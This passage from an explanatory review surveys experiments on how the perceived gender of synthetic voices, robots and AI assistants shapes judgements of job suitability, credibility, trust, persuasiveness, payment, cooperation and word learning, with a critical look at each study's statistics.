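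How far this applies to voice assistants is uncertain. The recordings were altered human speech, and the adults were predicting a child's future, not choosing a voice for a machine. They also had nothing else to judge by. But the experiment shows that resonance alone can change how well a speaker seems to suit a job, even when listeners know the speaker's sex. A developer who adjusts a synthetic voice's resonance to make it sound fuller might therefore change which jobs it seems to suit, without changing the gender people hear.

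### Robots as carers and guards

Researchers have been testing some of the same jobs with robots for longer. In an early experiment, Tay had 40 people at a university in Singapore meet a robot security guard, and they found it more useful and acceptable when its gender matched the stereotype of the job. *Understanding the effect of role gender and personality stereotypes on user acceptance* describes a larger programme that followed. First, 50 people sorted cards to show how they thought about social robots. Another 198 then answered a survey on whether they associated a gender and a personality with robot companions, domestic helpers, carers and guards. Once the researchers had established which stereotypes people shared, they tested what happens when a robot breaks them.

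In *When stereotypes meet robots*, Tay, Jung and Park (2014) showed 164 people a robot in a healthcare or security role. The robot came across as male or female, and as extroverted or introverted. People preferred the robot whose gender matched the stereotype for its role, and they preferred an extrovert for healthcare and an introvert for security. Personality had the stronger effect. This matters for voice studies because lively and flat voices also suggest different personalities, and few experimenters have made sure that their male and female voices are equally lively.

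These experiments are more than a decade old, and a recent one found only half of the pattern. Grassini and Guidi (2026) showed 314 people a picture of a robot with either a masculine or a feminine body. Some also read a description of the robot as either decisive and independent or gentle and understanding. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 7 for five stereotypically masculine tasks, such as guarding a home or repairing a bike, and five stereotypically feminine ones, such as looking after a child or providing therapy.

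The masculine robot scored 4.78 for the masculine tasks and the feminine one 4.29, while both scored 4.06 for the feminine tasks. Robots described as gentle also scored lower for masculine tasks, but no higher for feminine ones. These results only partly support role congruity, which predicts a penalty in both directions, but they fit the uneven evidence that Manzi found for people.

Grassini and Guidi give several reasons for caution. Most of their masculine tasks were mechanical and easy to picture, while the feminine ones depended on relationships, and people may have doubted that any robot could do those well. The pictures also differed in more than gender, since the masculine robot had broad shoulders and the feminine one had pink details. Neither robot looked very human, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people thought feminine robots suited feminine tasks only if the robots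 were highly humanlike.

That last point makes it risky to apply the result to voices. A modern synthetic voice can sound far more human than a robot looks, so people might see a female voice as an advantage in caring work even though they didn't see a feminine metal body as one. The Italian results don't settle this, because Giulia's lead over Antonio in healthcare was too small to be significant.

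### Reading the news

Broadcasting gives a more realistic test than housework because the job is mostly speaking. Keaton (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Computer?*, told listeners that a new app needed a voice and asked them to rate four candidates. In one experiment, 168 students heard two male and two female Google voices read either a news bulletin or a radio DJ's script. They rated each voice from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including how good it was for news broadcasting or radio DJing.

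Keaton was mainly interested in pronunciation. The scripts contained ten verbs ending in "-ing", such as "talking", and the voices dropped the "g" in none, some or all of them. Voices that never dropped the "g" got the best ratings for professionalism and intelligence when they read the news and the worst when they played the DJ. The same pronunciation therefore raised a voice's ratings in one role and lowered them in another, with no change of gender.

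The gender of the voice had no clear effect of its own on any of the ratings, but this is weak evidence that gender doesn't matter. Keaton found that the estimate was so uncertain that it reflected the model's starting assumptions more than the data. This is probably because the model also had a separate term for each voice. Each voice has only one gender, and with only two voices of each gender, it was hard to separate the effect of gender from the effects of the individual voices.

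Gender did matter in combination with pronunciation and the listener's own gender. Female voices that always said "talkin'" lost more credibility than male voices that did, so sounding casual on air may hurt a female voice more. Students also tended to rate voices of the other gender higher, the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts.

The students mistook a Google voice for a human in 27% of their judgements. Voices they identified as computers scored about ten points lower on a combined measure of trustworthiness and fitness for broadcasting. They rated each voice before judging whether it was human, so a poor impression might have led them to decide that it was a machine. Even so, how suitable listeners find a current synthetic voice for a job may partly depend on whether they think it is human.

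None of these recent experiments repeats the Italian one with up-to-date voices. The voices in Keaton's experiment are the closest to those in current products, but each listener considered only one kind of work, so the results cannot show whether a voice that does badly at reading the news would do well in a hospital.

### What a suitability rating measures

Average ratings in the Italian questionnaire can be hard to interpret because a 3 out of 5 meant "I do not know", while 2 meant "hardly suitable" and 4 "quite suitable". An average of 3 could mean that ten listeners had no opinion, or that five thought a voice ideal for security and five thought it hopeless. Several averages were close to 3, including those of both poor voices for security, and the researchers do not report how the answers were spread.

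The jobs were also vaguely defined. Anyone rating Edoardo for housework had to imagine a robot, a talking appliance or perhaps a man with that voice. "Security" might mean a guard at a gate or an alarm that speaks. Two listeners with the same stereotype could give different ratings because they pictured different things.

Gender and age seem to come to mind readily when people hear a synthetic voice, but they may think about which job it suits only when asked. Before their main experiment, Ross and colleagues asked 15 people each to describe, in their own words, the speakers they imagined behind ten synthetic voices. Of the 150 descriptions, 119 mentioned sex or gender, 88 an accent or place of origin, and 82 an age. The researchers do not list occupation among the common themes.

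Listeners may also guess what an experiment is about. In the Italian study, participants heard male and female voices in turn and rated each for the same four jobs, which made the purpose fairly easy to spot. Garnham and colleagues point out that people who want to help the researchers may then exaggerate a stereotype, while people who don't want to seem prejudiced may hide it. The purpose would be harder to guess if each person heard only one voice, but the study would need many more participants. Experiments that give job titles to speech models, such as those in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, avoid the problem of self-conscious listeners, but they measure the models' associations rather than people's.

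A rating of how well a voice suits a job can also reflect a more general impression, such as how trustworthy the voice sounds. Keaton used principal component analysis to find which answers rose and fell together. In the experiment with the Google voices, students' ratings of fitness for broadcasting were closely related to their ratings of trustworthiness, so Keaton merged the two. In another experiment, with 247 adults aged 40 or over, the two ratings were distinct enough to keep separate. The same question may therefore measure slightly different things in different groups, which complicates comparisons between younger and older listeners.

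Ratings also depend on what else people have just heard. In another experiment, Keaton played 191 students two human and two synthetic voices, all female. Students who heard the human voices first rated the synthetic voices lower than did those who heard the synthetic voices first. The Italian listeners heard good and poor voices mixed together, and the contrast may have made Giulia and Antonio seem better suited to every job than they would have alone. A company choosing between two good voices today would learn little from how much higher each scores than a poor one.

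## Is an AI voice more credible when its gender fits the task?

People who rate how well a voice suits a job have to imagine it at work. In other experiments, a program first does some of the work, such as teaching or giving advice, and people then say how much they believed it. Researchers call this credibility and often divide it into competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. If role congruity holds for machines, people should find the same words more credible when the voice's gender fits the subject.

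### Three stereotypes and 40 people

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) ran the classic experiment, with 40 participants and computers whose voices were the only sign of gender. Nass and Moon describe the procedure in a 2000 review. One computer, using a recorded male or female voice, taught participants facts about computers and technology and about love and relationships. A second gave them a written test. A third, also with a recorded male or female voice, gave a generally positive assessment of the first computer's teaching. Participants then rated the tutor and the assessor on paper.

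Participants' answers fitted all three stereotypes the researchers tested. They found a female-voiced tutor more informative than a male-voiced one about love and relationships, but less informative about computers. They thought the tutor more competent when a male voice praised it than when a female voice gave the same praise. They also found a female-voiced assessor less friendly than a male-voiced one, in line with the stereotype that women should not pass judgement. Afterwards, participants said they saw no difference between male- and female-voiced computers.

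Only the tutor's ratings show whether a voice is more credible when its gender fits the subject. The other two results concern authority, and a male voice could have scored higher on that whatever the topic.

With so few participants, only large differences could be statistically significant. If 20 people hear each voice, the average ratings have to differ by at least 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary) to reach the usual threshold. A smaller true difference would reach it only if chance exaggerated the difference in the sample. The 1997 results are therefore a better guide to the direction of the stereotypes than to their strength.

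### The same topics with commercial voices

In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou (2024) tried a modern version with 85 students at the University of California, Davis. A program called TutorBot, made to look like an app, taught each student ten facts about love and relationships (such as that eye contact can increase empathy and trust) and ten about computers and technology (such as that pressing a keyboard key closes an electrical circuit). After each topic, the students took a memory test and rated the tutor from 0 to 100 for competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability.

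The voices came from Amazon's Polly. Each student heard a male voice on one topic and a female voice on the other. Some students heard two American voices, while others heard two of Polly's Spanish voices, which read the English text with a Castilian accent.

The gender of the voice made no significant difference to the students' memory or any of their ratings, and neither did the combination of gender and topic. However, students rated the Spanish-accented tutors as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful.

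A non-significant result does not rule out a real effect, so the table shows how large an effect Jones and Zellou's data would allow. It converts their estimates into differences in standard deviations. The conversion assumes that they coded their conditions in the usual way, which makes each published coefficient half the gap between two conditions. The 95% range covers the true values reasonably compatible with the data.

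| Rating | Advantage when voice and topic matched | 95% range | Advantage of an American accent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | −0.02 to 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Likability | 0.18 | −0.18 to 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | 0.02 | −0.34 to 0.38 | 0.52 |

The estimates for competence and helpfulness lean towards the 1997 finding, and their ranges include a fairly large effect. Jones and Zellou also see a hint of the old pattern in the helpfulness ratings. The knowledge ratings, which are closest to what the original participants rated, show no sign of it.

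The ranges are wide because each student heard either two tutors who fitted the stereotype, with a woman's voice for relationships and a man's for technology, or two who clashed with it. Testing whether a match helps therefore means comparing two groups of about 42 people. A general preference for male or female voices can be tested much more precisely, by comparing each student's two ratings. The experiment is good evidence that these students had no such general preference, but weaker evidence that they didn't care whether the voice matched the topic.

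### Why the results might differ

American opinion polls show that more people consider women and men equally competent now than in 1997, and Jones and Zellou suggest that changing gender norms could explain their result. Their participants were also mostly women (61 of 85) and averaged under 20 years old, so they may hold weaker stereotypes than the general public. But Jones and Zellou also cite a 2020 study of voice assistants by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg that still found the old stereotypes, with people judging a female-voiced assistant more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one.

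People may also have grown used to machines that talk. A talking tutor was a novelty in 1997, but Jones and Zellou's students were children when Siri appeared. This would fit Heyselaar's suggestion that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. But the accent result fits that explanation poorly, because students who no longer treated a program as a social being would not be expected to look down on it for sounding foreign.

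Perhaps the students found the Spanish voices hard to follow, since those voices were reading a language they were not built for. Students remembered the facts about equally well in either accent, but this doesn't settle the question because the words also appeared on the screen. The text may also have weakened any effect of gender, because students could learn from it without paying much attention to the voice.

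Better speech technology is a less convincing explanation. If people stereotype computers because computers resemble people, a more natural voice should increase stereotyping. And the original experiment used recordings, so its voices probably sounded at least as human as Polly's.

It is also possible that people still hold gender stereotypes but no longer apply them to machines. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI*, presented in August 2026, describes two experiments on this. In the first, participants made decisions with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but as much from a female AI as from a male one. In the second, which used two types of task, gender inequality again did not extend to AI.

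This null result is stronger evidence than most because the first experiment did detect a bias against women, so the method could pick up a gender effect in its participants. However, being told or shown that a partner is female may have less effect than hearing a woman's voice, and accepting influence from a partner is not the same as finding that partner credible.

### A penalty for very feminine assistants

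In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked people to evaluate assistants that appeared female or male and performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. People did not prefer female assistants overall. They found the assistants they perceived as very feminine the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The credibility of assistants they perceived as masculine did not depend on the task.

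This differs from a general preference for matching, as these invented scores out of 7 show:

| Pattern | Female voice, feminine task | Female voice, masculine task | Male voice, feminine task | Male voice, masculine task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone should match | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only female voices must match | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In both rows, female and male voices average 4, so comparing only the averages would show no difference between genders. Both rows also show a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the voice depends on the task. Reporting an interaction is therefore not enough to show which pattern is present. Researchers also need to compare tasks separately for each gender, as Videira and DeAndrea do.

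The two patterns would also lead a company to different decisions. Suppose it sells a general assistant that helps with both recipes and car repairs. If people want every voice to match its task, the assistant loses some credibility on one of the tasks whichever voice it has. If only female voices have to match, a male voice is the safer choice, because its credibility stays the same across tasks while a female voice's rises and falls. A company whose product does only stereotypically feminine work would still gain by choosing a female voice.

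One reason for caution is that the result depends on how feminine people thought each assistant was. Researchers can randomly assign people to an assistant, but not how feminine they find it. Someone impressed by how an assistant handled a feminine task might then have rated it as more feminine, so credibility could partly have influenced perceived gender. The topic ratings in Mooshammer and Etzrodt's experiment with Kim had a similar weakness.

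The result also concerns conversational assistants in general, including text chatbots, so it bears on voices less directly than the TutorBot experiment does. The two findings may even be compatible. If only a very feminine impression causes a penalty, an ordinary stock voice such as Polly's might not be feminine enough to produce one. Jones and Zellou used a single American female voice and did not ask how feminine it sounded.

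Some other studies point to the same imbalance. In a large telephone experiment, *The Sound of Persuasion* found penalties for female AI voices that took political positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but none for male ones. Grassini and Guidi's results with robots match this pattern less closely, because the feminine robot was at a disadvantage on masculine tasks but had no advantage on feminine ones.

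### When the listener's gender matters too

A voice's gender can match the listener as well as the task. Zhang, Yang and Robert (2025), in *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles*, studied both kinds of match in self-driving cars that explain their actions aloud. They distinguished cognitive trust, the belief that the car is capable and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond with it. People trusted the car more in both ways when its voice shared their gender, but this helped less when that gender did not fit the role they expected the car to play.

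*Sound familiar* (UMSI, 2025), a University of Michigan article, describes closely related research with more than 300 American drivers. They watched six short videos of a car driving in different places while a voice explained the car's actions, and rated their trust after each video. A voice that matched the driver's gender but not traditional gender roles mainly increased emotional trust and did little to increase confidence in the car's abilities.

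This makes it hard to choose one voice for everybody. If most people expect a man's voice for driving, a male voice matches both the task and the gender of a male driver, but no voice can match both for a female driver. Average trust could hide a gap in how much men and women gain from the design.

Men and women also differed in Sollfrank and Kim's (2023) *The Effect of Gender Stereotypes in Voice Commerce*, which varied the gender of the assistant and of the product it recommended. Women preferred an assistant whose gender matched the product's, while men seemed to prefer a female assistant in general. Sollfrank and Kim emphasise the benefit of pairing a female assistant with a female-typed product, which improved people's impression of the assistant and led them to reconsider their earlier choice of product. This fits the bonus in Videira and DeAndrea's pattern, but it doesn't show whether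 a female voice also loses credibility when it recommends a male-typed product.

*Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which men and women both rated a finance coach with a female voice most favourably, even though people tend to associate finance with men. Men were most satisfied with a female coach that showed little agency, meaning that it was not very assertive, whereas women tended to prefer a highly agentic one. Gender stereotypes may have affected how the men thought a female coach should act more than whether they accepted a woman's voice in finance.

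### Health advice and other hard cases

Many tasks that assistants perform have no obvious gender. Health advice could remind people of a nurse, a doctor or a mother, and the findings on it are similarly mixed. In a study co-authored by the psychologist Chris Mayhorn and reported by National Geographic, people trusted a female voice more for medication advice and considered female voices more benevolent. Goodman, whose dissertation Mayhorn supervised, found a small advantage for the younger male voice over the younger female one.

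Deng, Zhang and Guo (2024), in *Do People Trust Female more than Male as a Voice Assistant*, suggest another reason a voice might seem credible. They randomly assigned 120 people to hear health information in a male or a female voice. The female voice seemed more humanlike, and people who found a voice more humanlike also found the information more credible. If that explains the effect, the female voice might have done just as well on a stereotypically male topic such as car repairs. An experiment with only one kind of task cannot show whether a voice is more credible because it fits the subject or because people simply like it better.

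Research on talking video characters has the same problem. Neuroscience News' *Realistic AI Avatars Boost Trust in Science Communication* describes experiments by Baake and colleagues in which viewers rated male avatars as more competent than female ones, but no different in integrity or benevolence. This could be because viewers associate science with men, or because they think men are more capable in general. The avatars also had faces, so the result is not about voices alone.

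People's judgments of an agent don't always follow gender stereotypes. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* lists a 2019 experiment in which people thought male agents had more emotional intelligence than female ones, whether the agents were humans or robots, although the stereotype of women as caring would suggest the opposite. In a 2020 experiment from the same review, a robot's perceived gender had no effect on how competent people thought it would be at different occupations, or on how much they trusted that competence.

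These results would be hard to combine in a meta-analysis, which pools many studies to estimate an average effect. If female voices are more credible on feminine tasks and less credible on masculine ones, the pooled effect of voice gender comes close to zero even though gender matters in every study. A useful meta-analysis would first have to classify each task, preferably from the participants' own ratings, as the hotel-robot researchers did for the bellman's job. It would also have to analyze competence and goodwill separately, because a female voice can be rated lower on one and higher on the other.

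### What role congruity predicts correctly

Role congruity is best at predicting what people expect of an assistant before it has done anything. In *How Can I Help You*, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry asked people about conversational agents with no assigned gender on commercial websites. People thought an agent should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. The suitability ratings for security and housework in the Italian study also measured expectations and showed the same tendency.

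The theory predicts people's reactions less reliably once they have heard the assistant at work. It correctly predicts that very feminine assistants lose credibility on masculine tasks, and that people trust a car's voice more when it fits the role they expect. But it wrongly predicts that masculine assistants lose just as much credibility on feminine tasks. Manzi's review of research on people shows much the same error in the theory's predictions about men.

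Expectations may matter less after an assistant has performed because people can then judge what it said. TutorBot's students had heard ten facts by the time they rated each tutor, and they could judge whether those facts seemed sensible. People who have only a name and a few seconds of speech have to rely much more on stereotypes. If this is right, a mismatched voice should hurt credibility most in the first moments of a conversation, or when users can't check the advice. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test that.

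Voice assistants may also have acquired a stereotype of their own. *Trust in gendered voice assistants* (2025) reports how much 343 people trusted a male, a female or an ambiguous voice. These are probably the same listeners as in the experiment with Kim, since the design and the number of participants match. They found the male voice particularly secure but the female voice more competent, which does not match traditional stereotypes. The researchers suggest that people have developed a separate gender role for voice assistants. People may expect a competent assistant to sound like a woman after years of hearing Siri and Alexa answer questions.

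### Does an ambiguous voice avoid the penalty?

If a very feminine voice is a disadvantage on some tasks, a gender-ambiguous voice might seem a sensible compromise. Arguably, it should even do better than a clearly masculine or feminine one, because if listeners use the topic to decide the gender of an unclear voice, the voice will match every task.

*Trust in gendered voice assistants* found evidence against this argument. The ambiguous voice did worse than the male and female voices on several aspects of trust. Even when listeners assigned it a gender, it did not necessarily have the same effect as a clearly male or female voice. The researchers attribute this to disfluency, the idea that people think less well of things that take more effort to categorise.

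An earlier study, *Female by Default* (Tolmeijer, Zierau and colleagues, 2021), had more encouraging results. It tested male and female voices at high and low pitch, as well as an ambiguous voice, on 234 people and two tasks. The traits people assigned to the voices showed signs of implicit stereotyping, but there was no significant difference in trust between the ambiguous voice and the others. Stereotypes can evidently affect how people see an assistant without changing how much they trust it.

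The studies may disagree because they used different ambiguous voices. Shifting the pitch and formants of an ordinary voice can make it sound slightly unnatural, and listeners might distrust it for that reason alone. Researchers could test this by shifting a clearly male and a clearly female voice by similar amounts, without making either ambiguous, and checking whether trust also falls.

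## Do people behave differently towards male and female AI voices?

People's ratings of a voice can differ from how they treat it. Someone can rate a female voice as less competent than a male one and still follow its advice, or give the two voices identical scores and then interrupt only one of them. People filling in a questionnaire often guess what the researchers want to know. Behaviour is harder to fake, partly because people may not notice that they are treating two voices differently. It is therefore a stronger test of whether a voice's gender matters, and it is usually what a company cares about.

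Behaviour is also a noisier measure, because a customer who hangs up on a female voice may be reacting to the voice, the price or an interruption at home. Random assignment spreads the other causes evenly between the voices, but researchers usually need a lot of people to detect a small effect.

### Persuasion by telephone

Much political research finds that women are on average less persuasive than men, though the evidence is mixed. The reason is hard to identify because men and women may also phrase their arguments differently, and listeners could be responding to the phrasing. Hiring actors doesn't solve the problem, because even trained actors struggle to keep gendered habits of speech constant in a live conversation, as Dolan explains in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (2026).

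An AI caller can follow the same instructions in a male or a female voice. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues used this in an experiment published in PNAS in 2026. They first asked about 4,300 US adults whether government spending on national defence does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy, and asked the same three questions about aid to the poor. They combined the three answers on each topic into one attitude score.

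Each participant then spoke by phone with an AI agent that tried to change their mind. The researchers randomly gave the agent a male- or female-sounding voice and one of the two topics. People tend to think of defence as a masculine issue and aid to the poor as a feminine one. Before assigning the calls, the researchers grouped participants by gender and party so that each voice spoke to a similar mix of people.

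The agent had the same instructions with each voice, but its words could differ because it generated its replies during the conversation. If people were ruder to the female voice, for example, the argument that followed would have been different too. The experiment therefore measured the voice's total effect, including how it changed the conversation. A recorded speech would better isolate the effect of the sound, but it would not let participants argue back.

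The caller's voice made no meaningful difference to how far people changed their views. Women were more open to changing their minds than men, however, and people's views shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor.

The size of the sample gives a good idea of what this result rules out. If about 2,150 people heard each voice, the margin of error for the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations, is:

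1.96 × √(1/2,150 + 1/2,150) ≈ 0.06

Any statistically nonsignificant difference would therefore have been below 0.06, and its 95% confidence interval could not have extended much beyond 0.12 in either direction. Even at 0.12, the average person who heard the more persuasive voice would be further along the attitude scale than only about 55% of those who heard the other voice. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow the interval, while losing participants would widen it. The classic 1997 experiment with talking computers could reliably detect only differences several times as large.

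An overall average can still hide a penalty on particular issues. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an earlier abstract by the same team, reports a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the evidence for no overall effect, because only about 1,075 people heard each voice on each topic. That gives a margin of error of about 0.08 for one topic and 0.12 for the difference between the two topics.

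A change of opinion is still a survey answer, but the questions were about defence or welfare rather than the caller, so participants had little reason to worry about seeming sexist.

Sales calls come closer to everyday behaviour. For *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomized field experiments in which chatbots made 123,946 calls to customers. They varied how the chatbot phrased its pitch as well as how it sounded:

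| Feature | What the researchers compared | Effect on persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrasing | Affirmative statements, questions and rhetorical wording | Affirmative statements worked best |
| Emotional tone | Gentle, stern and coquettish | Gentle and stern both beat coquettish |
| Age | How old the voice sounded | No overall effect |
| Gender | Whether the voice sounded male or female | An effect only in combination with tone |

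For example, customers might respond better to a female voice when it is gentle and to a male voice when it is stern. A company that compared only male and female voices could not choose the better voice for each tone.

The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. Jia and colleagues conclude that no single voice is best and that firms should match voices to circumstances. That advice is reasonable, but the detailed findings need to be replicated. Four features and four ways of dividing up the calls give 16 combinations, and about one would look significant by chance even if none mattered.

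### Sharing money with a machine

In October 2026, news outlets reported that people pay female AI assistants less than male ones. The research, by Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick and colleagues in Zurich and at SKEMA Business School, appeared in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. In the study, 189 office workers wore virtual-reality headsets and brainstormed about workplace problems with a series of AI assistants. After each task, they divided up to four Swiss francs between themselves and the assistant.

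Landymore describes three forms of assistant in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (2026): an ordinary chatbot, a desktop robot with no face or movement, and a humanlike avatar sitting beside the participant. Gull reports in *AI Needs to Become More Human* that people could talk aloud to the avatars, which took two or three seconds to answer. The avatar was called Johan for 93 participants and Johanna for the other 96, according to Loupia's *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins* (2026). Both versions ran on the same language model.

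Johan received an average of 2.96 francs and Johanna 2.54, and both men and women gave Johanna less. News reports such as Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) probably understate the gap, because readers will normally take "10% less" as a share of the man's pay. The 42-centime difference is about 10% of the four francs available, but 14% of what Johan received.

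The experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to the voice, because the researchers changed several things at once. Johan wore jeans and a T-shirt and had a male voice, while Johanna wore a skirt and had a female one. To isolate the effect of the voice, the researchers would have needed to give the same avatar each voice in turn, or to leave out the avatar and the name.

Participants also found Johanna less humanlike than Johan, although the two had scored similarly in a pilot study. People gave more to the humanlike avatars than to the chatbot or the robot, so Johanna may have earned less because she seemed less human, or because she seemed female. Boran notes in *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay* (2026) that the researchers can't tell which. They point to evidence that people sometimes see women as less than fully human. If that happened here, both explanations would involve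 the same prejudice. But the study used only one avatar of each gender, so Johanna could have seemed less human for a reason unrelated to gender, such as a stiffer face.

In follow-up interviews, 30 of 34 participants said they would trust and pay a male and a female assistant equally. The researchers call this a metacognitive blind spot, meaning that people believe in fairness without noticing when they depart from it. The interviews are a good reason to measure what people do as well as what they say. But each participant met only Johan or only Johanna, so the gap is between two groups and doesn't show that any particular person was mistaken. Some of those 30 people may have been right about themselves.

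The payments were not quite wages either, because the researchers told participants that the money would fund the AI's development. Someone who keeps an extra 42 centimes from a software project may not treat a colleague the same way.

In another experiment with real money, 402 people in the UK played the Prisoner's Dilemma (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*). In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. An icon and a line of text, rather than a voice, told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and whether it was female, male, non-binary or of no gender. Bonuses averaged £3.91, according to the paper's 2024 preprint.

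Participants also predicted what their partner would do, which helps to explain their choices. Someone who defects against a partner they expect to cooperate is exploiting that partner. Someone who expects the partner to defect may only be protecting themselves. Multiplying the published rates gives the share of all decisions of each kind, for human and AI partners together:

| What participants did | Female partner | Male partner |
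| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated | 59% | 40% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 20% | 11% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 21% | 49% |

People were both kinder to female partners and more likely to exploit them, because they expected female partners to cooperate. The pattern was similar with AI partners. Participants cooperated with 55% of female AI partners and 40% of male ones, and defections were most likely to be exploitative when the partner was a female AI.

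Bazazi and colleagues also report that people cooperated less with female AI than with female humans (55% against 62%). This result is weaker, because it was the only significant one among four such comparisons (p = .038) and a standard correction for four tests would require p < .0125. A test of all the cooperation rates together showed no sign that the effect of gender differed between humans and AI.

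The game stated each partner's gender in a label rather than conveying it through a voice, and participants knew almost nothing else about their partner. A voice also conveys warmth, an accent and perhaps an age, any of which could weaken or strengthen the effect of gender. The experiment shows that people can carry expectations about women and men over to a machine, but not that they would exploit a female-voiced assistant.

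### Interruptions and learning

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested how people react when a voice assistant makes mistakes. Equal numbers of men and women used an assistant for a simple task, without knowing that it was designed to make mistakes. The assistant had a feminine, masculine or neutral voice, and after a mistake it apologised or offered some form of compensation.

Gaskell reports in *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?* that men were more likely to interrupt the feminine assistant while it was making an error. They also responded more socially to it than to the masculine one. Participants often thought the feminine assistant was more capable, so interrupting it was not simply a sign of a low opinion. The men might even have interrupted it because they felt at ease, as people do when they talk over friends.

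Participants interrupted the neutral assistant much less and were more polite to it, although they found it less warm and more robotic. The researchers suggest that neutral voices could encourage more respectful conversations. But people may also have hesitated because the voice was unfamiliar, in which case their politeness would probably fade as they got used to it.

An assistant's gender can also affect how people behave towards one another. Gaskell describes research from Cornell University in which women spoke up more in meetings when an AI assistant was female than when it was male. The researchers thought women saw the female assistant as an ally. If so, giving every workplace assistant a male voice to avoid the stereotype of the female helper could lead women to speak up less.

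The clearest effect of voice alone comes from a language-learning experiment. For *Social associations between voices and semantics affect word learning in voice-AI contexts*, Zellou, Rácz and Barreda (2026) built a mock app called WordBot, which taught 231 people 16 invented words for everyday objects. Eight of the objects, including lipstick and a flower, had strong feminine associations, and the other eight, including a hammer and a football, had masculine ones. Each participant learned from one male and one female voice, both from Amazon's Polly. In the matching condition, the female voice taught the words for feminine objects and the male voice taught the words for masculine ones. In the mismatched condition, the voices swapped.

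Participants heard each word with its picture three times, with short quizzes in between. They then heard each word again and tried to pick the matching picture from 16, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. With ordinary voices, people in the matching condition got about 54% right. The researchers' estimates imply that a mismatch reduced this to about 39% (plausible range 30% to 48%).

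This is a large effect, and it could have gone the other way. Some theories of learning predict that surprises attract attention, so the word for lipstick should be more memorable when a man's voice teaches it. Zellou and colleagues favour another explanation, that people pay less attention to social cues that seem unreliable. They also describe a 2007 experiment in which people took longer to identify a voice as male or female when it spoke a word associated with the other gender. A mismatch may in itself make a task harder, whatever the listener thinks about men and women.

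Some of the gap may come from guessing. Someone who has forgotten a word but hears a female voice might pick a feminine object. This would raise their chance of being right to one in eight in the matching condition and lower it to zero in the mismatched one. Even if everyone did this with every forgotten word, it would account for only about 7 of the 15 percentage points. Participants also remembered fewer words when they later heard them in new voices, with the same pairing of gender and meaning. With more words left to guess, guessing should have made the gap at least as wide, but it was narrower.

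The researchers also altered the voices, giving the male ones a typical woman's pitch and resonance and the female ones a typical man's, without changing subtler features such as intonation. Most listeners then heard the opposite gender. Zellou and colleagues say that a mismatch mattered less with these voices, but the estimated reduction (0.42 on the scale of their statistical model) has a range from −0.4 to 1.26, so the mismatch may have mattered just as much as before, or even more.

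Different tasks may explain why WordBot's results differ from those for TutorBot, where matching the voice to the topic made no difference to memory. TutorBot's students could read the facts on the screen and understand them without connecting them to the speaker, whereas WordBot's students had to attach a meaning to a sound, and the voice was part of that sound. A mismatched voice might therefore be a problem for a vocabulary app but not for a history lesson with subtitles.

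### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how people knew the gender, what they stood to gain or lose, and what the researchers measured:

| Experiment | How people knew the gender | What was at stake | Outcome | Effect of gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political calls | Voice | Little | Change of opinion | None overall |
| Sales calls | Voice | Probably the customer's own money | Persuasion | Only in combination with tone |
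| Johan and Johanna | Voice, avatar, clothes and name | Up to 4 francs a task | Payment | Less for Johanna |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Written label and icon | A bonus averaging £3.91 | Cooperation | More cooperation with female partners, but also more exploitation |
| Faulty assistant | Voice | Little | Interruptions | Men interrupted the feminine voice more |
| WordBot | Voice | Course credit | Words learned | Fewer words when voice and meaning clashed |

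Financial stakes don't explain much about when a voice's gender matters. The sales calls fit the idea that people set stereotypes aside when their own money is involved, but gender mattered with Johanna and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people also had money at stake. The amounts were small, so a test with larger sums could still turn out differently.

A more explicit gender cue does not always have a larger effect. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people evaluated an AI manager that had chosen the best player in a team. When only text identified the manager as female, male or neither, gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, including trust and competence. The ratings depended much more on whether the manager had chosen the participant. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri,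 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which participants showed little preference for either gender at first. After the manager gave out an award, the winners were more positive about male managers, and female AI managers met with particular scepticism. These results are again ratings rather than behaviour, but they show that a gender label can have an effect in one experiment and none in a very similar one.

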